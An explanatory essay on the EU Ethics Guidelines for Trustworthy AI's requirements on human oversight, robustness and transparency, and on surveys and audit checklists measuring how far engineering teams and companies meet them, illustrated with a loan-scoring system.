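# The EU requirements for trustworthy AI on human agency, robustness and transparency, and how far development practice meets them

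## What the EU guidelines ask of developers

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a voluntary code for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people appointed in 2018 by the European Commission (the European Union's executive arm), wrote the guidelines and published them on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements that an AI system should meet to be called trustworthy. Three of these are human agency and oversight, which concerns whether people keep control of a system; technical robustness and safety, which concerns whether it works; and transparency, which concerns whether anyone can find out how it works. The other four are privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

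### Origins and legal force

By 2018 governments, companies and international bodies were all writing AI principles, and a firm selling across the European single market could not easily tell which to follow. The Commission wanted a single text that went beyond principles to practical steps. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the expert group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its members came from 28 countries and met nine times before they adopted the guidelines. Employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch sat beside people from the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital-rights group Access Now, along with philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists. The members are listed at the end of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a questionnaire that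 the group issued in July 2020. They worked by consensus, and although any member could write a dissenting opinion, nobody did. The need for consensus probably helps explain why so many of the duties below come with a qualifier such as "where possible".

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appeared on 18 December 2018, six months after the group's first meeting, and the public had six weeks to respond. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that presents the final text.

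The group revised the draft in response to those comments. Critics said the draft did not clearly separate ethics from law, so a company might offer good intentions in place of the legal compliance it owed. The group therefore made "lawful" and "ethical" separate conditions. Others asked what a developer should do when two requirements conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. It also reduced the ten requirements to seven and the five principles to four, dropping beneficence (doing good). Smuha reports that beneficence had been among the points on which the members disagreed most.

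The guidelines are not legally binding, because Commission expert groups cannot make law and this one was mandated only to give voluntary guidance. They did receive political backing unusually quickly. On the day they were published, the European Commission issued a formal policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It supported all seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them, while stating that the guidelines create no new legal obligations. It also noted that existing EU laws, such as those on product safety and personal data, already cover part of the same ground. In June 2019 the expert group recommended that lawmakers consider making traceability and advance oversight compulsory for systems that significantly affect people's lives. The Commission later described the seven requirements as a guide for its legislation, which became the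 AI Act in 2024.

### Components, principles and roles

Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially, since a well-meant system can still do harm. The group derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights, meaning the human rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter. The principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why). The seven requirements turn these principles into properties of a system and of the work around it. The guidelines end with a list of questions for checking the requirements, which the group published in 2019 as a pilot version.

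Under the EU guidelines, developers should apply the requirements in design and development. Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, should make sure the systems they use and the services they offer meet the requirements. End-users and the wider public have no such duties, but they should learn about the requirements and be able to ask that others uphold them.

When a firm builds software to score loan applications and sells it to a bank, the firm is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the bank's loan officers are the end-users. The applicants, who never use the software, are what the expert group calls "subjects". How strictly the requirements apply depends on the stakes. The Commission contrasts a system that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer. Loan scoring lies somewhere between the two, and it is a convenient example of what a developer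 would have to produce to meet each requirement.

### Human agency and oversight

Where a system could harm fundamental rights, the developer should assess that risk before development starts. The assessment covers whether the developer can reduce the risk or else justify it as necessary in a democratic society. The developer should also set up a channel for outside criticism. For the loan software, the firm would write a document before training the first model, naming the groups of applicants the score might disadvantage and explaining how it will test for this. The assessment list offers sample questions on discrimination, the rights of the child, personal data and free expression. It is less strict about timing, because the group there places the rights assessment before the self-assessment, which a team can begin when the product is already finished.

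The group uses "human agency" to mean that users can make their own informed decisions about a system. They need enough knowledge and the right tools to understand it to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. This requirement rests on a right already in EU data protection law: people need not accept a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Our loan firm would have to design a screen that shows the officer that an algorithm produced the score and which facts raised or lowered it, with a field for recording disagreement.

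The group also worries that users who know they are dealing with a machine will trust it too much. The 2019 pilot questions already covered such overconfidence, and the 2020 list includes the question "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" The underlying tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Further questions concern emotional attachment, addiction and manipulation, which matter far more for chatbots than for loan scoring.

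Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor a system, intervene in it, override it or decide not to use it. The expert group distinguishes three forms.

- **Human-in-the-loop**: a person can intervene in every decision cycle. A loan officer reviews each score before the bank answers the applicant.
- **Human-on-the-loop**: a person can intervene while the system is under design and monitors it in operation. The bank's analysts watch weekly approval rates and step in when these drift.
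- **Human-in-command**: a person oversees the system's whole activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. The bank's management can withdraw the software from mortgage decisions altogether.

The group does not rank the three, and it concedes that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A spam filter, for example, would be pointless if a person had to approve each message. A developer has to produce an oversight plan that sets out who watches the system, what they see, and how they override or stop it. The 2020 questions add that the overseers should have specific training, that someone should detect and respond to harmful effects, and that there should be a "stop button" or a procedure for aborting safely.

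The European Commission, repeating a sentence from the guidelines, states that the less oversight a human can exercise, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance is required", other things being equal. If an officer reads every file, some of the software's mistakes will never reach an applicant. Software that rejects people without human review has to be right more often when it is released, and only testing can establish that it is. The December draft tied the same rule to how much autonomy the developer gives the system. I think the final wording is better, because two equally autonomous systems can have very different supervision.

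The group does not tell developers how much more testing a system needs if it has no human reviewer. The rule is also based on the assumption that human reviewers catch errors, which should be tested experimentally.

### Technical robustness and safety

A robust system behaves reliably and as its makers intended, even under attack, after an error or in changed conditions. The expert group wants developers to anticipate problems and prevent them.

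Under robustness, the assessment list starts with security and names three kinds of attack specific to machine learning. In data poisoning, an attacker slips false records into the training data, so that a loan model learns, for example, that customers of a certain shop always repay. In model evasion, an attacker crafts an input that looks normal to a person but that the model misclassifies. The document defines the third attack, model inversion, in two different ways. The question describes an attacker who infers the model's parameters, while the glossary describes one who infers information about the training data. These threats need different defences, so a careful developer would have to cover both. The developer should produce a threat analysis for the particular system and the report of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in.

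Every system should also have a fallback plan. In both the draft and the final text, the system can either switch from a statistical to a rule-based procedure or ask for a human operator before it continues. The loan firm could write and rehearse a procedure in which the software stops scoring and passes files to an officer whenever the feed of credit records fails. By 2020 the group was asking developers to test their fallback plans and to have a procedure for handling results to which the system assigns low confidence.

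Accuracy is the ability to make correct classifications, predictions or recommendations. Where a developer cannot rule out occasional errors, the group says the system should indicate how likely they are. In the European Commission's words, decisions must be accurate "or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy". A developer can check this by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the software gives loan applicants a 10% risk of default, about one in ten of them should default.

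In a footnote to the 2020 questions, the group warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead. If five borrowers in a hundred default, software that never predicts a default is 95% accurate but useless to the bank. The group therefore suggests that developers also monitor false positives, false negatives and the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of real cases that the system caught. This software catches no defaults, so its F1 score is zero. The loan firm should therefore give its customer a test report that covers both kinds of error, and preferably state the likelihood of error beside each individual score.

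A reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. The 2020 glossary extends this to new inputs on which the system has not been trained or tested. An AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. Software can have either property without the other; for example, a loan model that gives the same wrong answer every time is reproducible but not reliable.

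To help with reproducibility, the guidelines recommend replication files, which let another person repeat each step of development from the first data collection to the results. The loan firm would archive the exact version of its data, the code, the settings and the random starting values of the training run. In the draft, the group wrote that independent evaluation should be able to confirm and reproduce a system's accuracy. The final definition does not specify who must repeat the experiment, so a firm can satisfy it by rerunning the experiment itself.

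### Transparency

Traceability means keeping records of data, methods and decisions that are good enough to explain an output. They cover how the developer gathered and labelled the data, which algorithm it chose and what the system decides in use. When a decision turns out to be wrong, someone should be able to find the cause and prevent another such error. In the loan case, the developer would build a log that stores the input data, model version, score and time for each application. An applicant who complains a year later can then learn whether the fault lay in an outdated address, a bad model update or the officer's judgement.

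Explainability concerns both the technical process and the human decisions around it. If a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a suitable and timely explanation that fits their expertise. A regulator and a rejected applicant need different documents, and for the applicant the firm might produce a short letter template that states the main reasons for a refusal in ordinary language. The organisation should also be able to explain why it uses the system and how far the output shapes its decisions, which the European Commission calls business model transparency.

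The expert group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such "black boxes" it asks instead for traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. How much explanation is needed depends on how severe the consequences of an error would be. This is a sensible concession, but it leaves developers to judge whether an explanation is possible and whether these measures are a good enough substitute.

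Communication is the simplest of the three elements of transparency. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and where fundamental rights require it, they should be able to choose a human instead. Practitioners and end-users should also learn what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it fails. The loan firm could meet most of this with a two-page product sheet that gives the score's intended use, its error rates and the kinds of applicant for whom it is unreliable (perhaps recent immigrants without a credit history).

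### Testing, validation and trade-offs

Validation means checking, on suitable data and in realistic conditions, that a system does what it should do. The expert group considers traditional software testing insufficient for AI, because some failures appear only when the data is realistic enough. It advises developers to test early and keep testing throughout the system's life, especially after deployment. The tests should cover every part of the system: the data, any ready-made models, and the behaviour of the whole. The testers should be as diverse a group as possible and use several metrics. The expert group also suggests "red teams", who deliberately try to break the system, and rewards for outsiders who report faults.

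*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) compares the pilot assessment list with SQuaRE, an international family of standards (ISO/IEC 25000) for measuring software quality, and shows why the older methods fall short. One standard measure divides the number of missing functions by the number listed in the specification. This works for a payroll program but not for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because the network has a single large function that nobody has specified case by case and that partly succeeds and partly fails. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose that experts in the field split the test data into meaningful parts, such as types of pedestrian and weather conditions, and measure each part separately. The loan firm could do the same with first-time borrowers and the self-employed.

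The comparison also showed that the standard had categories for economic, health and environmental risk but none for risk to human autonomy. Its notion of usability assumed a person giving commands to a passive tool. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose widening usability into "collaboratability", which would include controllability and explainability. Their work is conceptual and was not tested on a product. Still, it indicates that a company with good conventional quality control would have had no ready-made measure for much of what the expert group wants under oversight and transparency.

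The guidelines give less detail on validation data than one might expect. The draft warned developers not to put images of the same person in both the training set and the test set, since this would invalidate the test. A model trained on images of a person can recognise that person instead of the condition it should detect. The final text omits this warning and does not call by name for external validation, a check on data from a place or time that played no part in building the system. A developer could infer both requirements from the call for realistic data, but only by already knowing to look for them.

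Requirements can also conflict. A more explainable model may be less accurate. The draft also mentions that openness about a system can help people misuse it, and that a developer may need personal data protected by privacy rules to find and correct bias. The group asks developers to identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the conflict openly, weigh the options by their risk to safety and ethical principles, and document the reasons for their choice. If the loan firm picks a more accurate model over a more explainable one, it should have a dated memorandum that records the choice and names the person accountable for it.

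The group treats some rights as absolute and not open to trade-offs, and gives human dignity as an example. Smuha stresses that, under the guidelines, a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This is the closest the guidelines come to a prohibition, but they offer no test for recognising such a case.

### The 2020 assessment list

The expert group had planned to try out its list of questions on a few real uses before publishing it, but nine months was too short, so it proposed a pilot phase instead. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations could test the list and send in comments, and fifty of them gave in-depth interviews. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, came out on 17 July 2020 as a document and an online tool.

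Organisations fill in the list themselves. The group recommends using a mixed team of developers, data scientists, purchasing staff, lawyers, managers and the front-line employees who will work with the system, and it lets organisations drop or add questions to suit their sector. The questions often come in pairs, one on whether a risk exists and the next on what the organisation has done about it. For example, the question about over-reliance is followed by one about procedures to prevent it. Others are simple checks, such as "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" or "Are end-users or subjects informed that they are interacting with an AI system?"

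The questions leave out some of the guidelines' content. They cover whether the organisation has documented its processes for testing reliability and reproducibility, but not replication files. No question covers the separation of training data from test data, although the glossary defines accuracy as performance on examples that the model has not seen. The main question on explainability is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The group defines users as the people who operate or maintain a system, and calls the people it affects subjects. The loan firm could therefore truthfully answer yes after briefing the bank's officers without telling the applicants anything, even though the introduction to the questions states that the people affected must receive an explanation.

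The printed list has no pass mark. A team that spent an afternoon attacking its own software and one that hired specialists for three months can both answer yes to the question about red-teaming, and neither has to show evidence to anyone outside. Critics of self-assessment have seized on this weakness. In the list's disclaimer, the expert group's members offer no guarantee that a system assessed with it complies with the seven requirements.

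## Fourteen engineering practices derived from the requirements, and how many teams use them

In *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021) found that the guidelines do not specify actions for the people who build AI systems. The researchers looked for actions that others had already described, and compiled 14 practices for teams that use machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns its rules from data. They then surveyed teams worldwide to find out how many followed them.

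### Where the practices come from

The researchers searched Google and Google Scholar. Each query combined a name for the field ("machine learning", "deep learning" or "AI") with one of eight terms drawn from the guidelines' concerns, such as "robustness" or "auditable". They removed duplicates and anything published before 2016, but kept policy papers and other non-academic writing as well as journal articles. Thirteen relevant articles remained. When several articles described the same problem, the researchers merged them into one practice, with the problem as its reason and the proposed solutions as its content.

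A practice therefore entered the catalogue because somebody had recommended it, and no evidence that it prevents harm was required. The only reference for one fairness practice, keeping discriminatory attributes out of a model, is a recorded lecture.

Eight of the 14 practices serve the three requirements on oversight, robustness and transparency.

| Requirement | Practice | Adoption in the 2021 survey |
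|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Use interpretable models whenever possible | Slightly higher than most |
| Human agency and oversight | Decide trade-offs through an established team process | Among the highest |
| Technical robustness and safety | Assure application security | Lowest of all 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Perform risk assessments | Low |
| Transparency | Establish responsible AI values | Among the highest |
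| Transparency | Inform users that the product uses machine learning | Not among the highest or lowest |
| Transparency | Explain results and decisions to users | Slightly higher than most |
| Transparency | Provide safe channels to raise concerns | Slightly higher than most |

Of the other six, three concern fairness, one concerns privacy, and two (keeping audit trails and commissioning an outside audit) concern accountability.

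The practices cover the guidelines only partly. Neither practice under human oversight gives anyone the means to override or stop a system, although the process for trade-offs includes deciding whether to use machine learning at all. The practices under robustness don't cover fallback plans or validation. These gaps exist partly because the 14 practices extend an older catalogue of 29 by the same research group, which already included monitoring deployed models, keeping versions of data and code, and logging each prediction with the model version that made it. A team that read only the new practices would miss much of what the expert group wants under robustness and traceability.

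Even the combined list includes little on human oversight. The researchers' project, SE-ML, maintains the list online as *Engineering best practices for Machine Learning*, and none of the titles mentions a person overruling a model.

### Adoption in 2021 and since

Respondents rated each practice on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". For some practices they could also answer that the question did not apply, and more than a fifth did so for the practices on social bias and discriminatory attributes, typically because they had no data about people. In three months 103 people responded. Serban and colleagues excluded those who did not work in a machine-learning team or had skipped more than half of the questions, which left 42 responses.

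The paper describes adoption as "rather low" overall, because so many respondents chose "not at all" or "partially". Security had the lowest adoption, and risk assessments and outside audits were also near the bottom.

The survey had only 42 respondents, each 2.4% of the sample, so one or two different answers could reorder practices in the middle of the ranking. I would trust only the top and bottom. The sample is also too small to compare countries or kinds of company. Respondents graded their own teams, and people who volunteer for a survey on good engineering probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Both tend to inflate reported adoption, so actual adoption in 2021 may well have been lower.

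To explain the low adoption of security practices, the researchers point out that attackers had broken every published defence against adversarial examples, the doctored inputs used for model evasion, so a team that wanted to follow the advice had nothing reliable to install. They suspect that explanations and interpretable models were more widely used because data protection law already pushed companies towards them. *Why do ML engineers struggle to build trustworthy ML applications?*, by Serban and Visser, two of the four researchers, adds a result from a parallel study. Practitioners who ranked the considerations behind their system designs put performance and scalability above security, privacy and robustness.

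The SE-ML online catalogue grades 13 of the 14 practices as "advanced", but only three of the other 32. These grades may not explain the low adoption, because they may be partly based on it. Serban's slides, *Engineering best practices for machine learning*, treat low adoption as a sign of difficulty. The catalogue also grades telling users that a product contains machine learning as "advanced", although this takes only one sentence on a screen.

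Later work by the same circle of researchers is consistent with the 2021 ranking but gives no new ranking to compare with it. *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2022) combined a larger survey with interviews and found that larger and more experienced teams adopt more practices, but that the trustworthiness practices "tend to be neglected". *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams* (Deve, 2024), a Leiden master's thesis, used adoption data from 139 teams to sort 45 practices into levels of maturity. In 2025, SE-ML reviewed 108 new articles but did not run another survey. The 2021 ranking therefore reflects practice before chatbots became everyday products and before the EU had an AI law.

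Serban and colleagues wanted evidence that did not depend on self-assessment, and some now exists. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They chose projects that already showed some concern for responsible AI, so the sample probably makes practice look better than it is across the field. The projects contained 5,733 calls to specialised libraries, ready-made code for tasks such as protecting personal data or measuring bias. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the calls and fairness for 2.1%. They also read 382 of the projects' discussion threads about bugs and plans. Only 31 touched on any principle of responsible AI, and about ten of those concerned transparency.

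Developers logged how well their models performed, but not SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, or any comparable measure of fairness or privacy. This finding matters most for audit trails, because an auditor could learn from such logs how accurate a model was but very little about why it made its decisions. Counting calls is a crude method, since one well-placed call can be more useful than many careless ones, and shared code on GitHub may differ from commercial products. Still, the result agrees with what practitioners reported about themselves.

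### Checks for the AI Act

By December 2025 the EU had followed the guidelines with a law, the AI Act, whose strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" uses. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, is meant to show assessors what to examine. It uses the seven requirements as headings and adds four from the law: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. It divides these 11 headings into 48 narrower requirements, with 66 checks attached.

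Each check is either a control or a test. In a control, the assessor examines how an organisation works, including its responsibilities, documents and safeguards. A test measures how the system behaves under stated conditions. The researchers also label each check by its target, which can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

| Check | What the assessor does | Type | Target |
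|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override | Confirms that an operator can take control at any time during operation | Control | Processes, final product |
| Audit trails | Ensures that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions | Control | Processes |
| Human fallback | Checks that the system can hand over to a person when it fails | Control | Processes, final product |
| Red teaming | Examines whether someone has attacked the system to find weaknesses | Test | Processes, final product |
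| Model calibration | Reviews whether confidence scores match performance | Test | Model |
| AI identity notices | Verifies that users know they are dealing with an AI system | Control | Final product |

The full list has 53 controls and 13 tests. Five of the seven robustness checks are tests, as are two of the eight on transparency. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, so an assessor who followed them would confirm that a loan officer can overrule the software but would not measure whether officers do so when it is wrong. Some of the tests are indirect, such as the one for red teaming, in which the assessor finds out whether the developer did any.

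Calibration is the only check on accuracy under the robustness heading, and it is weak on its own. A model that gives every loan applicant the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. A later check, under technical documentation, calls for performance and validation evidence. Buscemi and colleagues do not set a pass mark for any of these checks, and they present the mapping as a reference that others should adapt.

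They tried the list on a system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe finished work, such as testing the detector with synthetic attacks and sending low-confidence detections to a person for verification. Others are instructions for the future, such as monitoring for changes in network traffic after a firmware update. The manual override entry describes engineers and operators overruling the detector and relabeling its decisions during development, but the check requires control during operation. The case shows that a company can sort its evidence with the list, but not whether the detector would pass.

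The two catalogues also classify some practices differently. Serban and colleagues put audit trails under accountability. Buscemi and colleagues put them under human oversight, with similar practices under accountability and record keeping, while the guidelines include traceability in transparency. A firm that assigns each requirement to a different employee could end up with three partial logs, or with none because each employee assumed a colleague was keeping one.

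### A model that screens loan applications

Suppose six developers have two months to deliver a model that screens loan applications for a bank. The model estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends approval below 5%, closer review between 5% and 15%, and rejection above 15%. A loan officer makes the final decision. These figures are invented.

For human oversight, the team needs to let the officer change a recommendation and give her a realistic chance of noticing when she should. The team could choose a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each fact, so that she can see when the software has counted the same debt twice. Once the system is in use, a log records each change, the officer's reason and, a year or two later, whether the borrower repaid.

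The developers cannot tell from the log alone whether officers miss errors. To find out, they could mix 40 files with deliberately wrong scores into a training exercise and count how many the officers correct. If the officers correct only 12, human oversight is failing even though the override function works. I expect a team in a hurry to skip this exercise because it takes up the bank's staff time, its result might delay the release, and the team can pass the manual-override check without it.

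Robustness begins with a risk assessment of who would gain by deceiving the model. A broker, for example, might submit hundreds of applications to learn which answers raise the score. SE-ML's *Assure Application Security* adds security reviews of the code to the penetration tests and red teaming that the expert group already asks about, and calls for all of this to be continuous because attackers keep improving. The team could take 1,000 rejected applications, change only the fields that applicants fill in without proof, such as job title or loan purpose, and count how many are then approved. It would keep the script, the model version, the number of changed decisions and a note of what it fixed.

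Judging by the survey, this is probably the first thing the team will drop when time runs short. The bank will ask for the accuracy on past loans, and the team already has that figure. The developers might still install a monitor for drift (a change in the kind of applicant or in the economy that makes old patterns unreliable), but without deciding how large a change should trigger an alarm or who has to respond.

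Transparency involves a notice to applicants, an explanation for those who are turned down, and an audit trail. Under SE-ML's *Provide Audit Trails*, the team should keep production logs that link each decision to a model and its training data, a checklist that explains why it chose that model, a record of how the training data were distributed, and a list of known failure modes. The team can test the explanations with a simple experiment. If a letter gives two missed payments as the reason for a rejection, a developer deletes them from the file and runs the model again. If the risk barely changes, the letter gave the wrong reason. The results of a few hundred such runs are evidence that the letters are truthful, which a template cannot provide.

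Even under a tight deadline, the team would keep the notice and a basic log. It would more likely drop the experiment on the letters and the records about the training data, because nobody notices they are missing until an applicant complains. Without those records, the bank could tell her what her score was, but not that the training data included only 30 people in her line of work.

### Whether better methods are enough

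In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Writers on AI ethics had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, but he thought the comparison with medicine was misleading. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, while a developer works for a company whose interests may differ from those of the people its product affects. Medicine also has proven methods for applying its principles and bodies that hold practitioners to account. He thought AI development lacked all of this, so agreement on principles could hide how little had changed in practice.

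The engineers reply that teams can translate the requirements into practices and make these part of normal development. They are right about translation. The two catalogues give a developer plenty to do, and the loan team could have started on most of it in its first week. But Mittelstadt's word was "proven", and the catalogues offer less evidence that the practices work. Serban and colleagues collected recommendations, and their survey's one question on the effects of the trustworthiness practices could gather only respondents' impressions. Buscemi and colleagues drew on standards, an auditors' manual and highly cited papers, which is a sensible way to choose checks but doesn't show that they work. The missing evidence is a comparison of similar systems built with and without a practice, to see which ones harm fewer people.

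The evidence on shared aims favours Mittelstadt. Serban and Visser think that practitioners know about the ethical risks but that more traditional concerns, such as getting a system to scale, hold them back. A company can adopt the most widely used practices in the survey, a process for trade-offs and a statement of values, without giving anything up. It could, for example, have a process for trade-offs and still settle every one in favour of speed.

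Accountability has changed most since he wrote. The 2021 survey found that outside audits were rare. Under the AI Act, a company must demonstrate that its high-risk system conforms, either through internal control or through an outside body, and the 2025 checks exist for that purpose. This makes the company answerable, but individual engineers still have no equivalent of a medical register that they can be struck off.

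Both catalogues also start rather late, after somebody has decided to build a system in a certain way. Requirements engineering comes before that decision and involves finding out what users and others need, resolving conflicts between those needs, writing the result down as a specification and checking it with the same people. Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems*, found it absent from many frameworks for ethical AI, whose authors often treated it as a self-evident part of design and gave no process for it. The researchers narrowed more than 17,000 search results to four systematic surveys, some of which covered over 100 frameworks each, and also looked closely at three frameworks. They did not count how many frameworks have this gap, and their recommendations have not yet been tried in industry.

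In an interview for the Chalmers university news item *EU's AI act could face implementation challenges*, Cabrero-Daniel called the recommendations they had examined "either too fluffy, contradictory, or not feasible". SE-ML's *Insights into Recent Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* says requirements engineering is "notably absent" from its own catalogue of practices.

The omission matters because people with different aims have to agree on something definite at this stage. "Officers can override the score" would become "officers correct at least 30 of 40 planted errors", and the bank, the developers and ideally some borrowers would have to argue about the number. SE-ML points out that such promises are difficult in machine learning because nobody can reliably predict from the data how well a model will perform or how explainable it will be. The loan team could not guarantee 30 at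 the outset, but it could write down the target, run the exercise and report the result. If officers corrected only 12 errors, a named person at the bank would have to decide whether that was good enough.

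## What software companies do when compared with the requirements

The survey of engineering practices covered only machine-learning teams. A year earlier, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the software industry more broadly, with answers from 249 people in 211 companies, 106 of which developed AI systems. It appeared about a year after the EU guidelines, and the researchers knew of no earlier survey that had asked companies what they did about AI ethics.

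### A survey of 211 companies

Of the companies, 111 were Finnish, 53 were American, and the rest came from 18 other countries. Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland collected most answers in face-to-face interviews with fixed questions and the rest online. They bought the American answers from SurveyMonkey, a firm that sells access to panels of respondents. Of the respondents, 68% rated their influence on their company's software at 4 or higher on a scale that went up to 7.

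The questions covered transparency, accountability, responsibility and predictability. Human oversight was not among these themes, but several answers bear directly on robustness and transparency.

| Subject | What respondents reported | Nearest EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback plan for irregular behaviour | 48% of organisations had one | Robustness |
| Unexpected behaviour | 34% of companies had had problems with it | Robustness |
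| Misuse | 51% of organisations believed their system could not be misused | Robustness |
| Documentation | 43% of those who answered thought the legal minimum was enough; 26% had little or none | Transparency |
| Tracing decisions to individuals | 43% of companies could do it | Transparency |
| Liability | 39% of respondents skipped the question or did not know | Accountability |

Some percentages are of companies, others are of respondents, and some exclude people who skipped the question, so small differences between rows mean little.

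About half of these organisations had the fallback plan that the expert group asks for. Many of the other respondents had none or did not know whether they had one. Most respondents considered their systems predictable, although a third of the companies had already had trouble with unexpected behaviour. Both can be true, since software that fails on only a few days a year feels predictable to the people who maintain it, but a fallback plan is meant for those days. The published totals do not show whether the companies that had had trouble later wrote a plan.

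The belief that misuse is impossible is harder to defend. For example, an applicant can lie to loan-scoring software about his job, and a bank can use the score to choose between job candidates. A company that sees no way to misuse its product has no reason to pay for the threat analysis and penetration test that the expert group recommends. This may partly explain why security came last in the later survey of practices.

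Companies considered transparency important, yet a quarter of respondents reported little or no documentation. The mismatch seems to arise because they took transparency to mean mostly whether their own developers, and to some extent users, could understand the data and algorithms. They did not apply the idea to how they developed the system. Few had considered transparency towards public authorities, and 19% answered "I don't know" when asked about it. Vakkuri and colleagues doubted their own figure of 43% for tracing decisions to individuals, because many of these companies' open-ended answers about their work did not support it.

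Respondents were also unsure where their responsibility ended. Of those who answered, 36% thought a company had done enough once it met the mandatory standards, and that users were then responsible for their own safety. About half felt personally responsible for any harm their software caused, though they largely did not know who would ultimately be held accountable.

The researchers originally set out to measure how much better AI companies understood AI ethics than other software companies did. They found no notable difference, so they pooled the answers, and they conclude that companies treat AI as just another feature, at least where ethics is concerned. They did not publish separate figures for the two groups. With about a hundred companies in each, the survey could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points, but a large lead for the AI companies is unlikely. The EU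 guidelines assume that AI needs more than ordinary software does, for example in testing. If AI companies had shared this view, many more of them than of the other companies should have had a fallback plan.

Vakkuri and colleagues also infer that AI ethics guidelines had had no notable effect on practice. The EU guidelines could hardly have had one yet, since a company is unlikely to rebuild its procedures within a year. The survey is therefore more useful as a baseline for later studies than as a test of the guidelines.

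### Familiar and unfamiliar requirements

Two years later, much of the same team directly compared the practices of 39 companies that work with AI against all seven requirements in the guidelines and found a "notable gap" (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2022, *How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?*). The gap was clearest for two requirements that the companies did not tackle: societal and environmental well-being, and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

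Joel Tolvanen, a co-author of the gap analysis, had already found the same two requirements missing at Finnish companies that develop AI. Tolvanen's master's thesis, *Development of Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems Artificial Intelligence's Viewpoint* (2020), reports that these companies pursued trustworthiness mainly through accountability, transparency and technical robustness. Tolvanen's summary does not list human oversight among either these main efforts or the neglected requirements. Companies may also pursue a requirement without meeting it, as the figures on fallback plans and documentation suggest.

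In the gap analysis, Vakkuri and colleagues describe the neglected requirements as novel for software development. This suggests that companies could work on robustness and transparency without learning anything new, because they had tested and documented their products long before they used AI. It would also explain why AI companies and other companies gave such similar answers in 2020. But these older practices don't cover everything the expert group means by robustness and transparency. For example, a company can document its code thoroughly and still have no record of where its training data came from.

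Managers interpret the requirements in terms of what they already know. For *Implementing AI Ethics*, Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023) interviewed ten executives and consultants from ten Finnish software companies, using the EU requirements as their reference. The interviewees had no shared understanding of what an ethical requirement was. Some equated it with ordinary business ethics or with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Others thought of technical qualities such as reliability, or of risks to the business and its customers.

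The executives implemented only the requirements that were already law, mostly those on privacy. They saw no financial value in the rest because customers did not ask for it. If customers would not pay for strong ethical consideration, one executive said, "then I am not ready to build it". Another distrusted government intervention and thought that customers should decide, which also leaves the other requirements unimplemented as long as customers don't ask for them.

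Risk management was the most promising way to introduce ethical requirements into these companies, because they already had procedures for it. Agbese and colleagues connect the executives' concern about risk with the EU requirement of technical robustness and safety. They propose that top managers name the main ethical risks, middle managers turn these into a plan, and development teams keep lists of the risks in their own projects. They concede that the scheme does not emphasise how managers should identify the ethical requirements.

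A company's risks also differ from those of the people its product affects. If the loan software stopped working, the bank would complain within the hour, so the developer would list that risk. A slow rise in wrongful rejections might never make the list, because the rejected applicants are not the developer's customers and may not know that anything went wrong. Managers who treat robustness as a business risk will probably address the first problem and neglect the second.

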